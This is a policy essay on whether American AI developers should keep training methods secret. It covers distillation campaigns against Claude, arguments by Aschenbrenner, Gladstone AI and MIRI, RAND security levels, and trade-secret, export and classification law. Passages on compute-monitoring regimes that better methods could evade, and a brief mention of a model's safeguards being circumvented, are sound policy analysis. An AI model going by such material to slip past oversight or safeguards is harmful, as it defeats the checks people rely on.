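The scale of distillation shows that the companies find it worthwhile, but not how good their models would be without it. MeriTalk reports the advisory's totals as billions of tokens over millions of interactions. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times even the 130 billion or so that MiniMax may have collected from Claude. But a model can learn much more from a token of a worked solution than from a token of ordinary web text, and 4 billion tokens of worked solutions were enough to make the Qwen models far better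 at mathematics. The totals are therefore compatible with distillation being very important in post-training, but they provide little evidence about its importance in pre-training.

The evidence is also stronger against MiniMax than against DeepSeek. Anthropic says that when it released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. MiniMax had apparently made distillation a regular part of developing its own coding model. DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges with Claude, less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1 into Qwen, though it may have collected many more from other American models.

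The advisory also objects that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 leaves out the cost of data from distillation. The objection is fair, but the price of the answers would probably not change the total much. At $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. The larger omission is what the American developer spent to build a model that could give those answers, which DeepSeek did not have to pay.

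Much of what made V3 cheap, such as its method of balancing the experts and its scheduling software, could not have come from another model's answers. MiniMax and Z.ai also spent more than three-quarters of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs. Some of that may have gone to processing distilled data, but it is more than one would expect from companies that mainly copied other models' answers.

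The gap between Chinese and American models gives a rough limit on how much distillation could have helped Chinese developers. America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power would put them 8 to 12 months behind if their methods were equally good, but their best models are about 6.5 months behind. If distillation explains why the gap is smaller than expected, it saved them 1.5 to 5.5 months. It could have saved them more if their own methods are worse than American ones, because it would then be making up for that as well.

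Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up. The advisory later took the opposite view, but the scale of the distillation campaigns does not by itself show that she was wrong. The best test would be to retrain one of these models without the answers taken from American models. Only the Chinese developers could do that, and they have little reason to publish the result.

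## The case for keeping training methods from rival states, and the objections

Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of American ones despite having far fewer chips, partly by copying. If American companies made their methods harder to copy, their lead might grow. Several writers want the US government to make sure that they do. Their argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries hold military and economic power.
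2. Better training methods multiply the value of chips.
3. A rival that obtains the methods can cancel America's advantage in chips.
4. Developers can keep the methods secret for long enough to matter.
5. Keeping them secret costs less than losing them.

Almost nobody disputes that better methods let developers get more out of the same chips, although estimates of the rate of improvement differ widely. Critics have challenged all the other premises.

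### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*. He expects developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people can, and soon afterwards superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. He thinks that superintelligence will settle military competition between states and that a lead of even a few months could be decisive.

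He assumes that each year's improvements in training methods are worth about 3× as much compute, before counting gains from post-training. He thinks that over the years until AGI, American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute to whoever holds them. He guesses that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese developers by perhaps 3×. On those figures, a year of leaked methods would undo the effect of the controls.

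Aschenbrenner also argues that methods need strong protection years before weights do. A stolen model soon goes out of date, but developers will use the methods they are finding now in every later model, including the first ones able to do AI research. In 2024, he expected developers to run short of training text and to overcome the shortage with new methods such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A rival without those methods would be unable to do so, however many chips it had.

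He wants the lead partly for safety. A country one or two years ahead could spend six months checking that its most advanced systems were under control. If it were only one or two months ahead, it would have no time to spare.

Aschenbrenner knows OpenAI's security from working there, but he also has a dispute with the company. It fired him in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. He later started an investment fund focused on AI.

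### Gladstone AI and Anthropic

Harris and Harris (2025) make a similar case in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They run Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, and interviewed over 100 specialists. Current and former researchers at leading developers told them that some individual methods could each let an adversary train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such a method to another in ten minutes. In their hypothetical example, a model that costs $10 billion to train with public methods costs $1 billion with stolen ones.

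Gladstone advises the government to assume that China already knows every method American developers know today, and to protect the ones they find next. But it doesn't name a stolen method, and it admits it has no specific information about which Chinese companies would have received any. Most of its sources are anonymous. Its public example is also doubtful. It credits three techniques in DeepSeek's V3 with a more than tenfold gain, but one of them mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, and Meta's Llama 3 70B used only about twice as much compute as V3, though it performed worse. Gladstone would benefit if officials took the threat seriously, and it repeatedly offers them private briefings in the report.

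Anthropic's *2028* puts much less weight on secrecy. It describes two possible futures for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains ground by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper models abroad. Anthropic thinks the outcome depends mainly on chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and distillation.

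Anthropic's proposals would mostly burden chip sellers and its Chinese competitors, while the vetting and monitoring that Harris and Harris recommend would burden developers like Anthropic. This may help explain why the two papers have different priorities.

### A case that names no rival

Other writers worry about training that needs less compute, no matter who benefits from it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they come to think it too dangerous. He considers a plan in which states ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and check that nobody uses the chips for forbidden training. The plan works only as long as training dangerous models requires large clusters.

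Better methods weaken the plan because they make smaller training runs dangerous. Governments have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually a cluster too small for anyone to monitor is enough to train a dangerous model. Suppose training such a model takes 100,000 chips today and the largest cluster a developer could hide has 1,000. If the compute requirement falls 3× a year, the hidden cluster would be enough in just over four years. At 10× a year, it would take two. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and says the whole approach would probably fail if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

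That extreme case may never happen, because some of the largest known savings appear only in large training runs. But the hundredfold fall in the example is well within what researchers have already seen.

Secrecy only partly helps this plan, because a method's inventor can still use it to train with fewer chips. A draft treaty by Scher and others at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore prohibit the research itself, including any that makes pre-training or post-training more efficient. Aschenbrenner and the MIRI researchers both want methods kept secret, but their reasons are incompatible, because his argument depends on American researchers continuing to find new methods and theirs ultimately implies that everyone should stop.

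MIRI's researchers have also proposed secrecy as a separate measure. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of high-risk methods. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list protecting methods as one way to limit proliferation. But in *The Closing Window*, Barnett's five recommendations are for governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, follow AI capabilities, and pursue diplomacy, with no recommendation to guard methods.

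Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that guarding today's methods would delay a secret project but could not assure other countries that the project hadn't since found new ones. Researchers developed about half the methods on Barnett's earlier list with no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

Small groups pose a different problem from states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving particular attention to post-training methods, because a small team can use them to improve a public model without paying for a full training run. For such a team, access to the public model matters at least as much as the method. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly says that publicly releasing weights that could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival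 superpower.

### Would a lead of months decide anything?

Aschenbrenner assumes that China will race for superintelligence once its leaders understand what it could do. But Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, said in written testimony to the House select committee on China that Chinese policymakers currently want a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, healthcare, research and government services, and are not trying to achieve AGI. If AI brings economic power mainly through wide use, a country that puts six-month-old models into most of its factories may gain more than one that has the newest model but uses it little.

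Anthropic accepts part of this. It calls model capability the most important area of competition, but says China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

The case for a lead is stronger in computer security. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a country had such a model months ahead of its rivals, it could repair its own software and attack theirs before they had repaired it. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. The danger from such models therefore doesn't depend on whether Beijing is aiming for AGI.

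Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months could settle the whole competition also assumes that AI systems will soon take over AI research and sharply accelerate progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress had probably not become self-sustaining by September 2026. Until it does, a short lead gives temporary advantages like those Mythos gave.

### Do chips matter more than methods?

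IAPS compares compute to oil because compute is scarce, valuable and concentrated enough to control. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government can watch so few suppliers, but it can't watch the spread of an idea that someone can explain in a ten-minute conversation.

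This makes chips easier to control than methods, but not necessarily more valuable. Losing a threefold advantage in methods has the same effect as losing one in chips, so Aschenbrenner's comparison with export controls is sound in that respect.

However, stealing methods removes only the part of the American lead that comes from methods. A Chinese developer that copied every American method would still have fewer chips. If China already has every American secret, as some advise assuming, its lag of about six and a half months must come from its shortage of chips or from the time it takes to put a copied method to use.

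Aschenbrenner answers that China may be able to build much larger data centres than the United States, in which case equal methods would be enough for it to win. Current chip production makes that unlikely in the near future. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. While China remains so short of chips, secrecy adds to America's lead but doesn't decide who is ahead. Secrecy would matter much more if the United States relaxed its chip controls or China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers.

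### How long would the secrets last?

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and Chinese developers did obtain the most important new method of the time, reinforcement learning for reasoning. But they don't seem to have needed to spy, since anyone could see what OpenAI's o1 did.

Aschenbrenner believes that companies can protect their methods if they try. He estimates that only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and monitor closely. He points to trading firms, which keep strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. But unlike trading firms, AI companies sell the public a product built with their methods, and competitors can learn from a model's abilities which kind of research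 paid off.

Some methods are easier to hide than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast reasoning models, which outsiders noticed and reverse-engineered, with subtle training tricks that leave no visible sign in the finished model. They write that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon others discover them and better methods replace them. Secrecy probably works best for methods that customers can't detect and that show their value only in large experiments, because a rival with few chips would struggle to discover them independently.

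Even with perfect security, rivals would still have published research and their own ideas. Scher suggests that the methods outsiders can learn from open-source developers are perhaps several months behind the frontier. Toner warned the Senate against assuming that Chinese progress rests solely on theft, because Chinese AI scientists are innovative. If they find a method independently, keeping it secret delays them only until then.

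### What secrecy would cost American research

Aschenbrenner concedes that strict security might slow each American company by about 10%. He argues that no company will accept that slowdown alone, because it would fall behind its competitors. He thinks the country would still be better off if all of them accepted it, because keeping "90%-speed algorithmic progress" as a national advantage is better than keeping none.

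If methods improve 3× a year and secrecy slows a developer to 90% of its normal speed, the developer gains 7.2× over two years instead of 9×. Losing that fifth of its effective compute is worthwhile if secrecy denies its rival methods worth more than about 1.25×. At half speed the developer would gain only 3×, and the threshold would rise to 3×. The case for secrecy therefore depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which nobody has measured. Aschenbrenner also compares total secrecy with total leakage, though real companies are somewhere in between.

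Harris and Harris describe continuous monitoring of staff, inspection of personal phones and laptops, and detailed checks on families and travel, and they accept that these measures frustrate researchers. They warn that falling behind China because of excessive security would be as bad as falling behind because of theft.

Advocates of open research also object that secrecy reduces the number of people who can test and improve a method. American developers benefited for years from published work such as the Transformer paper. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws a parallel with computer security, where companies also warned that openness would harm innovation. Transparency grew anyway, and it doesn't seem to have crippled the industry. But the parallel is weak evidence about training methods, because revealing one helps a company's rivals train better models, while revealing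 how a company's security works helps its customers by letting outsiders find and report flaws.

The leading American companies already keep most of their methods private, so better protection against spies would take little away from open research. A government rule that stopped universities and open-model developers from publishing would take away far more. Harris and Harris thank DeepSeek for publishing its techniques, though they advise against publishing American ones in return.

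Suspicion of foreign researchers may be the most damaging part of keeping training methods secret. A senior researcher at a leading American developer told Harris and Harris that well over half of the research staff at such companies were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officials told them that China pressures people with relatives or property there, including some American citizens. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the risk that officials in such a country could detain visiting researchers until they disclosed confidential ideas.

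These threats don't depend on a researcher's loyalty, so hiring people it trusts isn't enough to protect a company. But if it excludes everyone with family in China, it will lose some of its best staff, and they may take what they know to a Chinese competitor. Harris and Harris call this a direct trade-off between security and depth of talent. They propose faster and better vetting, and a wider version of a programme that lets US national laboratories employ foreigners. They don't estimate how many researchers would leave or stay away. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions currently remain there, so the United States could lose many of them if it becomes less welcoming.

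### Who would check the companies?

If training methods become national secrets, fewer outsiders will be able to check whether companies train their models safely. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns of a broader shift in which decisions about who may use advanced models move from open politics to national security. That shift has already begun. In 2026 the American government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, saying that someone had found a way round its safeguards. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the government gave the company no evidence or details.

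CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* argued that the government can protect companies' trade secrets and monitor their technology at the same time. This is right for government oversight, because inspectors with security clearances could examine a training method without publishing it. Many safety tests also need only the finished model. But independent researchers would find it harder to tell, for example, whether a method had taught a model to conceal its reasoning, and the public would have to trust the inspectors.

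Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes a compromise. Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harm excessive government secrecy does, nevertheless compares leading AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. For intermediate ones, he would combine mandatory disclosure and safety evaluations with enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as new algorithms. The methods used to build models would become state secrets only for high-risk models. But one training method can improve models in all three groups, so the government would have to classify it before anyone knew how it would be used, or wait until it had already spread.

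Monitoring research to stop forbidden work, as the MIRI treaty would require, carries larger risks. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the tools for political repression or for suppressing legitimate research.

### Does secrecy feed a race?

The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for claiming both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should stay well ahead of China. When American companies describe AI as more dangerous, Beijing has more reason to see them as part of a military project and their safety rules as a way to hold China back. Both governments might then take closer control of their AI companies, and each would see the other's move as preparation for conflict.

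Some Chinese reactions fit this account. According to the same essay, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models convinced Chinese analysts that Washington won't let a company's safety commitments stand in the way of national security. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst described China as "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Official Chinese policy calls for technology that is "self-reliant and controllable", and American restrictions strengthen the argument for that policy.

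Executives at Chinese AI companies seem more concerned about chips. Anthropic quotes one who called the effect of supplying export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese officials, by contrast, publicly credit the country's own scientific strength. These quotations mostly come from Western writers who chose them to support a position, and none of the speakers was discussing secret training methods. Beijing may object much less to an American company guarding its own research than to export controls, which stop Chinese companies from buying something they want.

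Anthropic replies that a close race is more dangerous than a large lead, because companies under pressure release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that China will have more reason to cooperate if it is clearly behind. Aschenbrenner argues for a lead of one or two years for the same reasons. But whether a lead makes AI safer depends on what the leader does with it, and a company that earns money by staying ahead has a strong reason not to slow down. China might also respond to a growing gap by taking more risks to close it.

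### Fermi's graphite

Aschenbrenner's best historical example of useful secrecy comes from the early work on nuclear reactors. The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In autumn 1940, Enrico Fermi finished new measurements suggesting that graphite would work. Leo Szilard asked him not to publish them. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but eventually agreed.

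Early in 1941, Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong, and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. No published figure contradicted him, and the German project pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner, who relies on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for much of the story, says this ultimately doomed the German effort. That may be too strong, since the German project was far smaller than the American one, but Fermi's silence probably did leave Bothe's error uncorrected.

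A rival might drop a training method such as Chinchilla's rule, as Bothe dropped graphite, because it shows almost no benefit in small tests. A published result from a large run could correct the error, so a leader that hides such results can cause a rival to choose the wrong methods as well as delay it.

But the cases also differ. Few people knew Fermi's result, and he had no customers who could see signs of it. Aschenbrenner himself says thousands of people across the leading AI companies have access to the most important secrets. Many laboratories now test similar ideas, so a mistake like Bothe's is less likely to last. A training method also loses its value once someone finds a better one, whereas Fermi's measurement stayed true.

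A better training method helps a hospital's model as much as an army's, whereas bomb designs had few civilian uses. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a similar objection about chips. According to the Cairo Review, he said that he recommends graphics processors to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". Huang wants to sell more chips, but he is right that they have many ordinary uses.

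*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that the United States could classify sensitive AI research much as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear secrets. It notes that nine states have nuclear weapons and that no other group has been widely reported to have one. But secrecy may be only part of the reason nuclear weapons have not spread further. Soviet spies obtained details of the American design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A terrorist group that knows how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to make.

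Chips play a part in AI similar to that of uranium in nuclear weapons, so the nuclear record supports controlling chips at least as much as hiding methods. But better training methods cut the number of chips a developer needs threefold every year, and the uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen at that rate. Controls on chips will therefore weaken as methods spread, as controls on uranium have not.

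## What can be done to keep methods secret, and what it costs

Companies can limit who learns a training method, and courts can punish people who steal one. Governments can restrict exports, sanction companies that copy American models, or agree with other governments to limit the research itself. Most of these measures were designed for files, machines and products, and they work less well for an idea that one person can remember.

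### Telling fewer people

Anthropic tells employees about a compute multiplier only if they need to know. Amodei described this policy to Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 and said that, as a result, very few people could leak all of the company's multipliers, though more could leak one. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI has similar rules. During the development of o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office space. OpenAI also kept proprietary technology on computers with no internet connection, scanned fingerprints at some doors, and blocked unapproved outside connections. Outsiders can't tell how strictly either company applies its rules.

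A method is much less likely to leak if fewer people know it. If each person who knows it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 86% with 2,000 people and about 5% with 50. A foreign intelligence service would concentrate on those 50, so the actual risk would be higher than 5%, but the company could also watch them more closely.

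Researchers can't improve a method they don't know about, or notice that it conflicts with one of their own. The gains from separate methods often overlap, so two teams that can't see each other's work might each report a valuable method and learn only from an expensive test that using both saves little more compute than using one.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the protection a developer would probably need against a certain class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to training methods in July 2026, after consulting 20 experts. The table gives the attacker for each level and some of the measures the 2026 extension adds to protect methods.

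| Level | Attacker | Measures added for methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills, a few days and $1,000 | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypted devices and messages; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or a malicious employee | Formal compartments with their own access lists; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research |
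| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Encryption between compartments; networks cut off from the internet; shielded and soundproof rooms; limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and a leading state's resources | No one works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments; staff with security clearances; no remote work; living quarters on site |

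The levels are cumulative, and a developer can choose different ones for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already meet the first two levels for methods. Some may not meet level 2 for weights, which requires storing them only on servers. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

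### What changes when the asset is a method

Weights are easier to protect than methods because they are one large file. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte. If a data centre limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need more than three months to copy a file that size. The same limit would not stop a few lines of code from getting out, and a person can memorise a short method.

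Developers also can't keep methods only on servers, because researchers have to discuss them, write them down and use them in code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal a method, 38 of them taken from the earlier work on weights. The six they added include getting information from former employees, drawing secrets out of researchers in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their experts considered human sources the greatest threat, and rated several routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs at level 1.

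Dividing knowledge into compartments is therefore the main defence at the higher levels. At level 4, the operating system prevents even a privileged user in one compartment from reading another's files, so a planted employee should be able to steal only one set of methods. A developer may also plant false information and see where it turns up. This could catch a leaker, but a researcher who believed the false information might waste compute on a method that doesn't work.

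A company's own AI tools can undo these divisions between teams. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show one team's methods to another, and a model trained on internal documents might reveal them to customers. The RAND researchers propose controlling the use of secret methods as training data from level 2 and banning assistants that run on outside computers at level 4. A developer could still run its own model on the isolated network, but the model would need the same access limits as the people using it.

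### How much would this slow research?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at levels 1 and 2 and noticeable constraints at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would probably completely change how a company works. They do not estimate how much research would be lost, and their panel was not well placed to do so, because most members specialised in security or intelligence and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise.

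The experts mostly agreed that defending against states would take strong, expensive measures, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential.

Aschenbrenner's guess of a 10% slowdown seems low for the measures he wants to protect against a determined state. In *Situational Awareness*, these include moving all researchers into secure government-style facilities, monitoring them constantly, and requiring several people to approve any code before it runs. Finding a good method takes many small experiments, so a delay before each one could easily reduce a researcher's output by more than a tenth. The simpler measures he recommends first, such as adopting the practices of secretive hedge funds,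 might slow research far less.

A company probably couldn't reach the top security level alone. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal an advanced model's weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could reduce the chance below 10%. Secure buildings and staff vetting also take years to set up, so a developer has to start before it has a method worth protecting this way. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for AI data centres, but securing data centres would protect weights better than what researchers know.

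### Trade-secret law acts after the loss

American law can protect a training method as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The method doesn't have to be written down. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court.

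Arnold calls prosecutions of this kind reactive, because they catch spies who have already got in. They may deter other thieves, but they can't restore the lead. The delay between theft and conviction matters more for methods than for most secrets. A jury convicted Linwei Ding three years and eight months after he began copying Google's documents. If methods improve 3× a year, the best method when he started would have needed more than 50 times as much compute as the best method when he was convicted.

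Trade secret law also lets anyone discover a method independently or work it out from a product they obtained properly. A competitor that saw what o1 could do and rebuilt the training method from published research would not have stolen a trade secret.

Methods are hardest to protect when a departing employee remembers them. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can't stop people from taking a job merely because of what they know. Many trading firms, which Aschenbrenner holds up as an example, have contracts that pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for months. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most agreements that would prevent employees from joining a competitor. Changing that would help companies keep their methods secret, but researchers would also carry fewer useful ideas between American companies.

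Secrecy agreements can also discourage employees from reporting dangerous work. The 2016 act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official to report a suspected violation of law. A training method that makes a model harder to control may not break any law, so this protection might not apply. RAND's second level includes protection for whistleblowers, but each company would decide what that covers.

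### Export rules for knowledge

US export rules apply to knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department controls "technology", which includes information needed to develop, produce or use an item on its control list. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and showing it to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export". The department treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents are exempt.

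The control list covers technology for making advanced chips, but has no general entry for language model training methods. Adding one would immediately affect hiring, because a company would need a licence before it could explain a listed method to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, even within the same office. Many foreign-born researchers at American developers are presumably now citizens or permanent residents, and so exempt, but nobody has published the share who would need licences.

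A control on methods would also have large gaps, because the rules exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists normally publish and share. A company could need a licence to email a method to a laboratory in Beijing but be free to post it on a public website. The exclusions protect universities and open research, but they also mean the control would mainly restrict companies that already keep their methods secret.

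### The control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to the weights of some AI models, but not to training methods. The rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for close allies and for models whose weights anyone could download.

Better methods would also have weakened the rule. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2025 would need about 10²⁵ two years later. Developers could then have exported an equally capable model without a licence, unless the government had kept lowering the threshold.

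The Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the old rule "has never been enforced", so the rule provides no evidence about whether controls on weights work.

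The November rule restricts access to chips instead. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that will provide companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. At the speed assumed in the first section's example, 750 chips could perform about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in 35 days. A company with a method that cut compute needs tenfold could use them to do what would otherwise take 7,500 chips, so the limit's effect also depends on which companies have the best methods.

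Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, opposes new chip controls by describing how an earlier export control backfired. In 1998, he voted for a law that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American restrictions. The example is less relevant to training methods, which companies don't sell. But controls on model weights could carry a similar risk, since foreign customers who feared losing access to American models might choose Chinese ones.

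### Could the government classify a method?

A government order that prevented researchers from publishing a method would face a constitutional challenge. American courts call such an order a prior restraint on speech and presume that it violates the First Amendment. In 1979, a federal judge did temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

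Encryption is a closer comparison. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a licence to publish encryption code abroad was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide, so the law on publishing code remains unsettled. A company can enforce secrecy much more freely than the government can, because its employees agree to it by contract.

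Ordinary classification wouldn't cover most training methods either. The 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A method a company developed with its own money doesn't qualify. The government could get around this by paying companies to do the research under classified contracts, but security clearances normally require American citizenship, so many of the researchers who understand the methods would have to leave the project.

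The Atomic Energy Act goes further by restricting information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. A similar law for AI would have to define which training methods are dangerous. That would be harder than defining a nuclear weapon, because most of these methods have both civilian and military uses.

The government can also issue secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Defence agencies can ask the patent office to keep a patent application secret and withhold the patent, and the inventor may then claim compensation. Thousands of these orders are in force. But patents eventually become public, so a company that wants to hide a training method has no reason to apply for one, and without an application the patent office usually has nothing to review.

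### Making distillation harder

Measures against distillation protect a model's abilities more than its training method. Companies first try to identify accounts that collect training data, which is difficult because rivals spread the work over many accounts. The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which could look like a busy programmer's usage.

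Followers also hide among ordinary customers. According to the September advisory from American agencies, cited in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. Stricter screening blocks more of these accounts but also more honest customers. If a company has 10 million honest accounts and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will lock out 10,000 people.

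Screening can't stop a follower from buying conversations that honest customers have already had. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says that foreign developers buy such logs. The account holder really did ask the questions, so nothing about the account looks suspicious. But the buyer can't choose the questions, so it probably gets less useful training material than it would from its own campaign.

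A developer can also hide the model's reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Hiding the reasoning leaves rivals with less to copy, although they can still train on the final answers or ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning. It also takes away one way for outside researchers to study how the model reached an answer, including whether its reasoning shows signs of deception.

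The September advisory recommends altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A company might shorten the explanations or make them less useful for training. Honest customers mistaken for distillers would get worse answers without knowing why, which may harm them more than being locked out. The advisory doesn't say how to avoid this.

American companies have also begun to share information about distillation attempts, as Semafor reported in April. Sharing helps because a network that one company blocks can move to another company. It works best when companies pass on details such as internet addresses and payment records, so better detection means less privacy for customers. None of these sources measures how much any of these defenses has reduced distillation.

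### Threats of sanctions

After the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft, CNN reported. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List, and the Commerce Department usually refuses one. Sanctions can also block a company's American assets and dealings.

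The threat was less convincing because the government had already held back from listing DeepSeek. Officials from several agencies approved the listing in 2025, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in June 2026. The Commerce Department had not published any additions to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters' sources said the administration wanted to avoid worsening relations with China. Worse relations could hurt American manufacturers, since China controls most of the supply of the rare-earth minerals they need.

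By early December 2026 there had been no public report of the government listing or sanctioning a company for distillation. The State Department's sanctions in October concerned files Ding had taken from Google. Listing a developer might not stop its distillation, since it could still get access through resellers. The bigger effect would be to make chips and other American technology harder to obtain, which might discourage distillation by companies that can still get them.

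China has promised countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware. ITPro reports that China's commerce ministry also said American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models". If the United States punished distillation under a broad definition, American developers that train on the outputs of Chinese models could face the same treatment.

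### Bills in Congress

Existing laws are poorly suited to stopping distillation. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, points out that American prosecutors can hardly enforce computer-fraud law against people overseas. Under trade-secret law, a developer would have to show that a competitor's model gained a particular ability from answers collected from the developer's model, which is difficult when the competitor's training data is secret.

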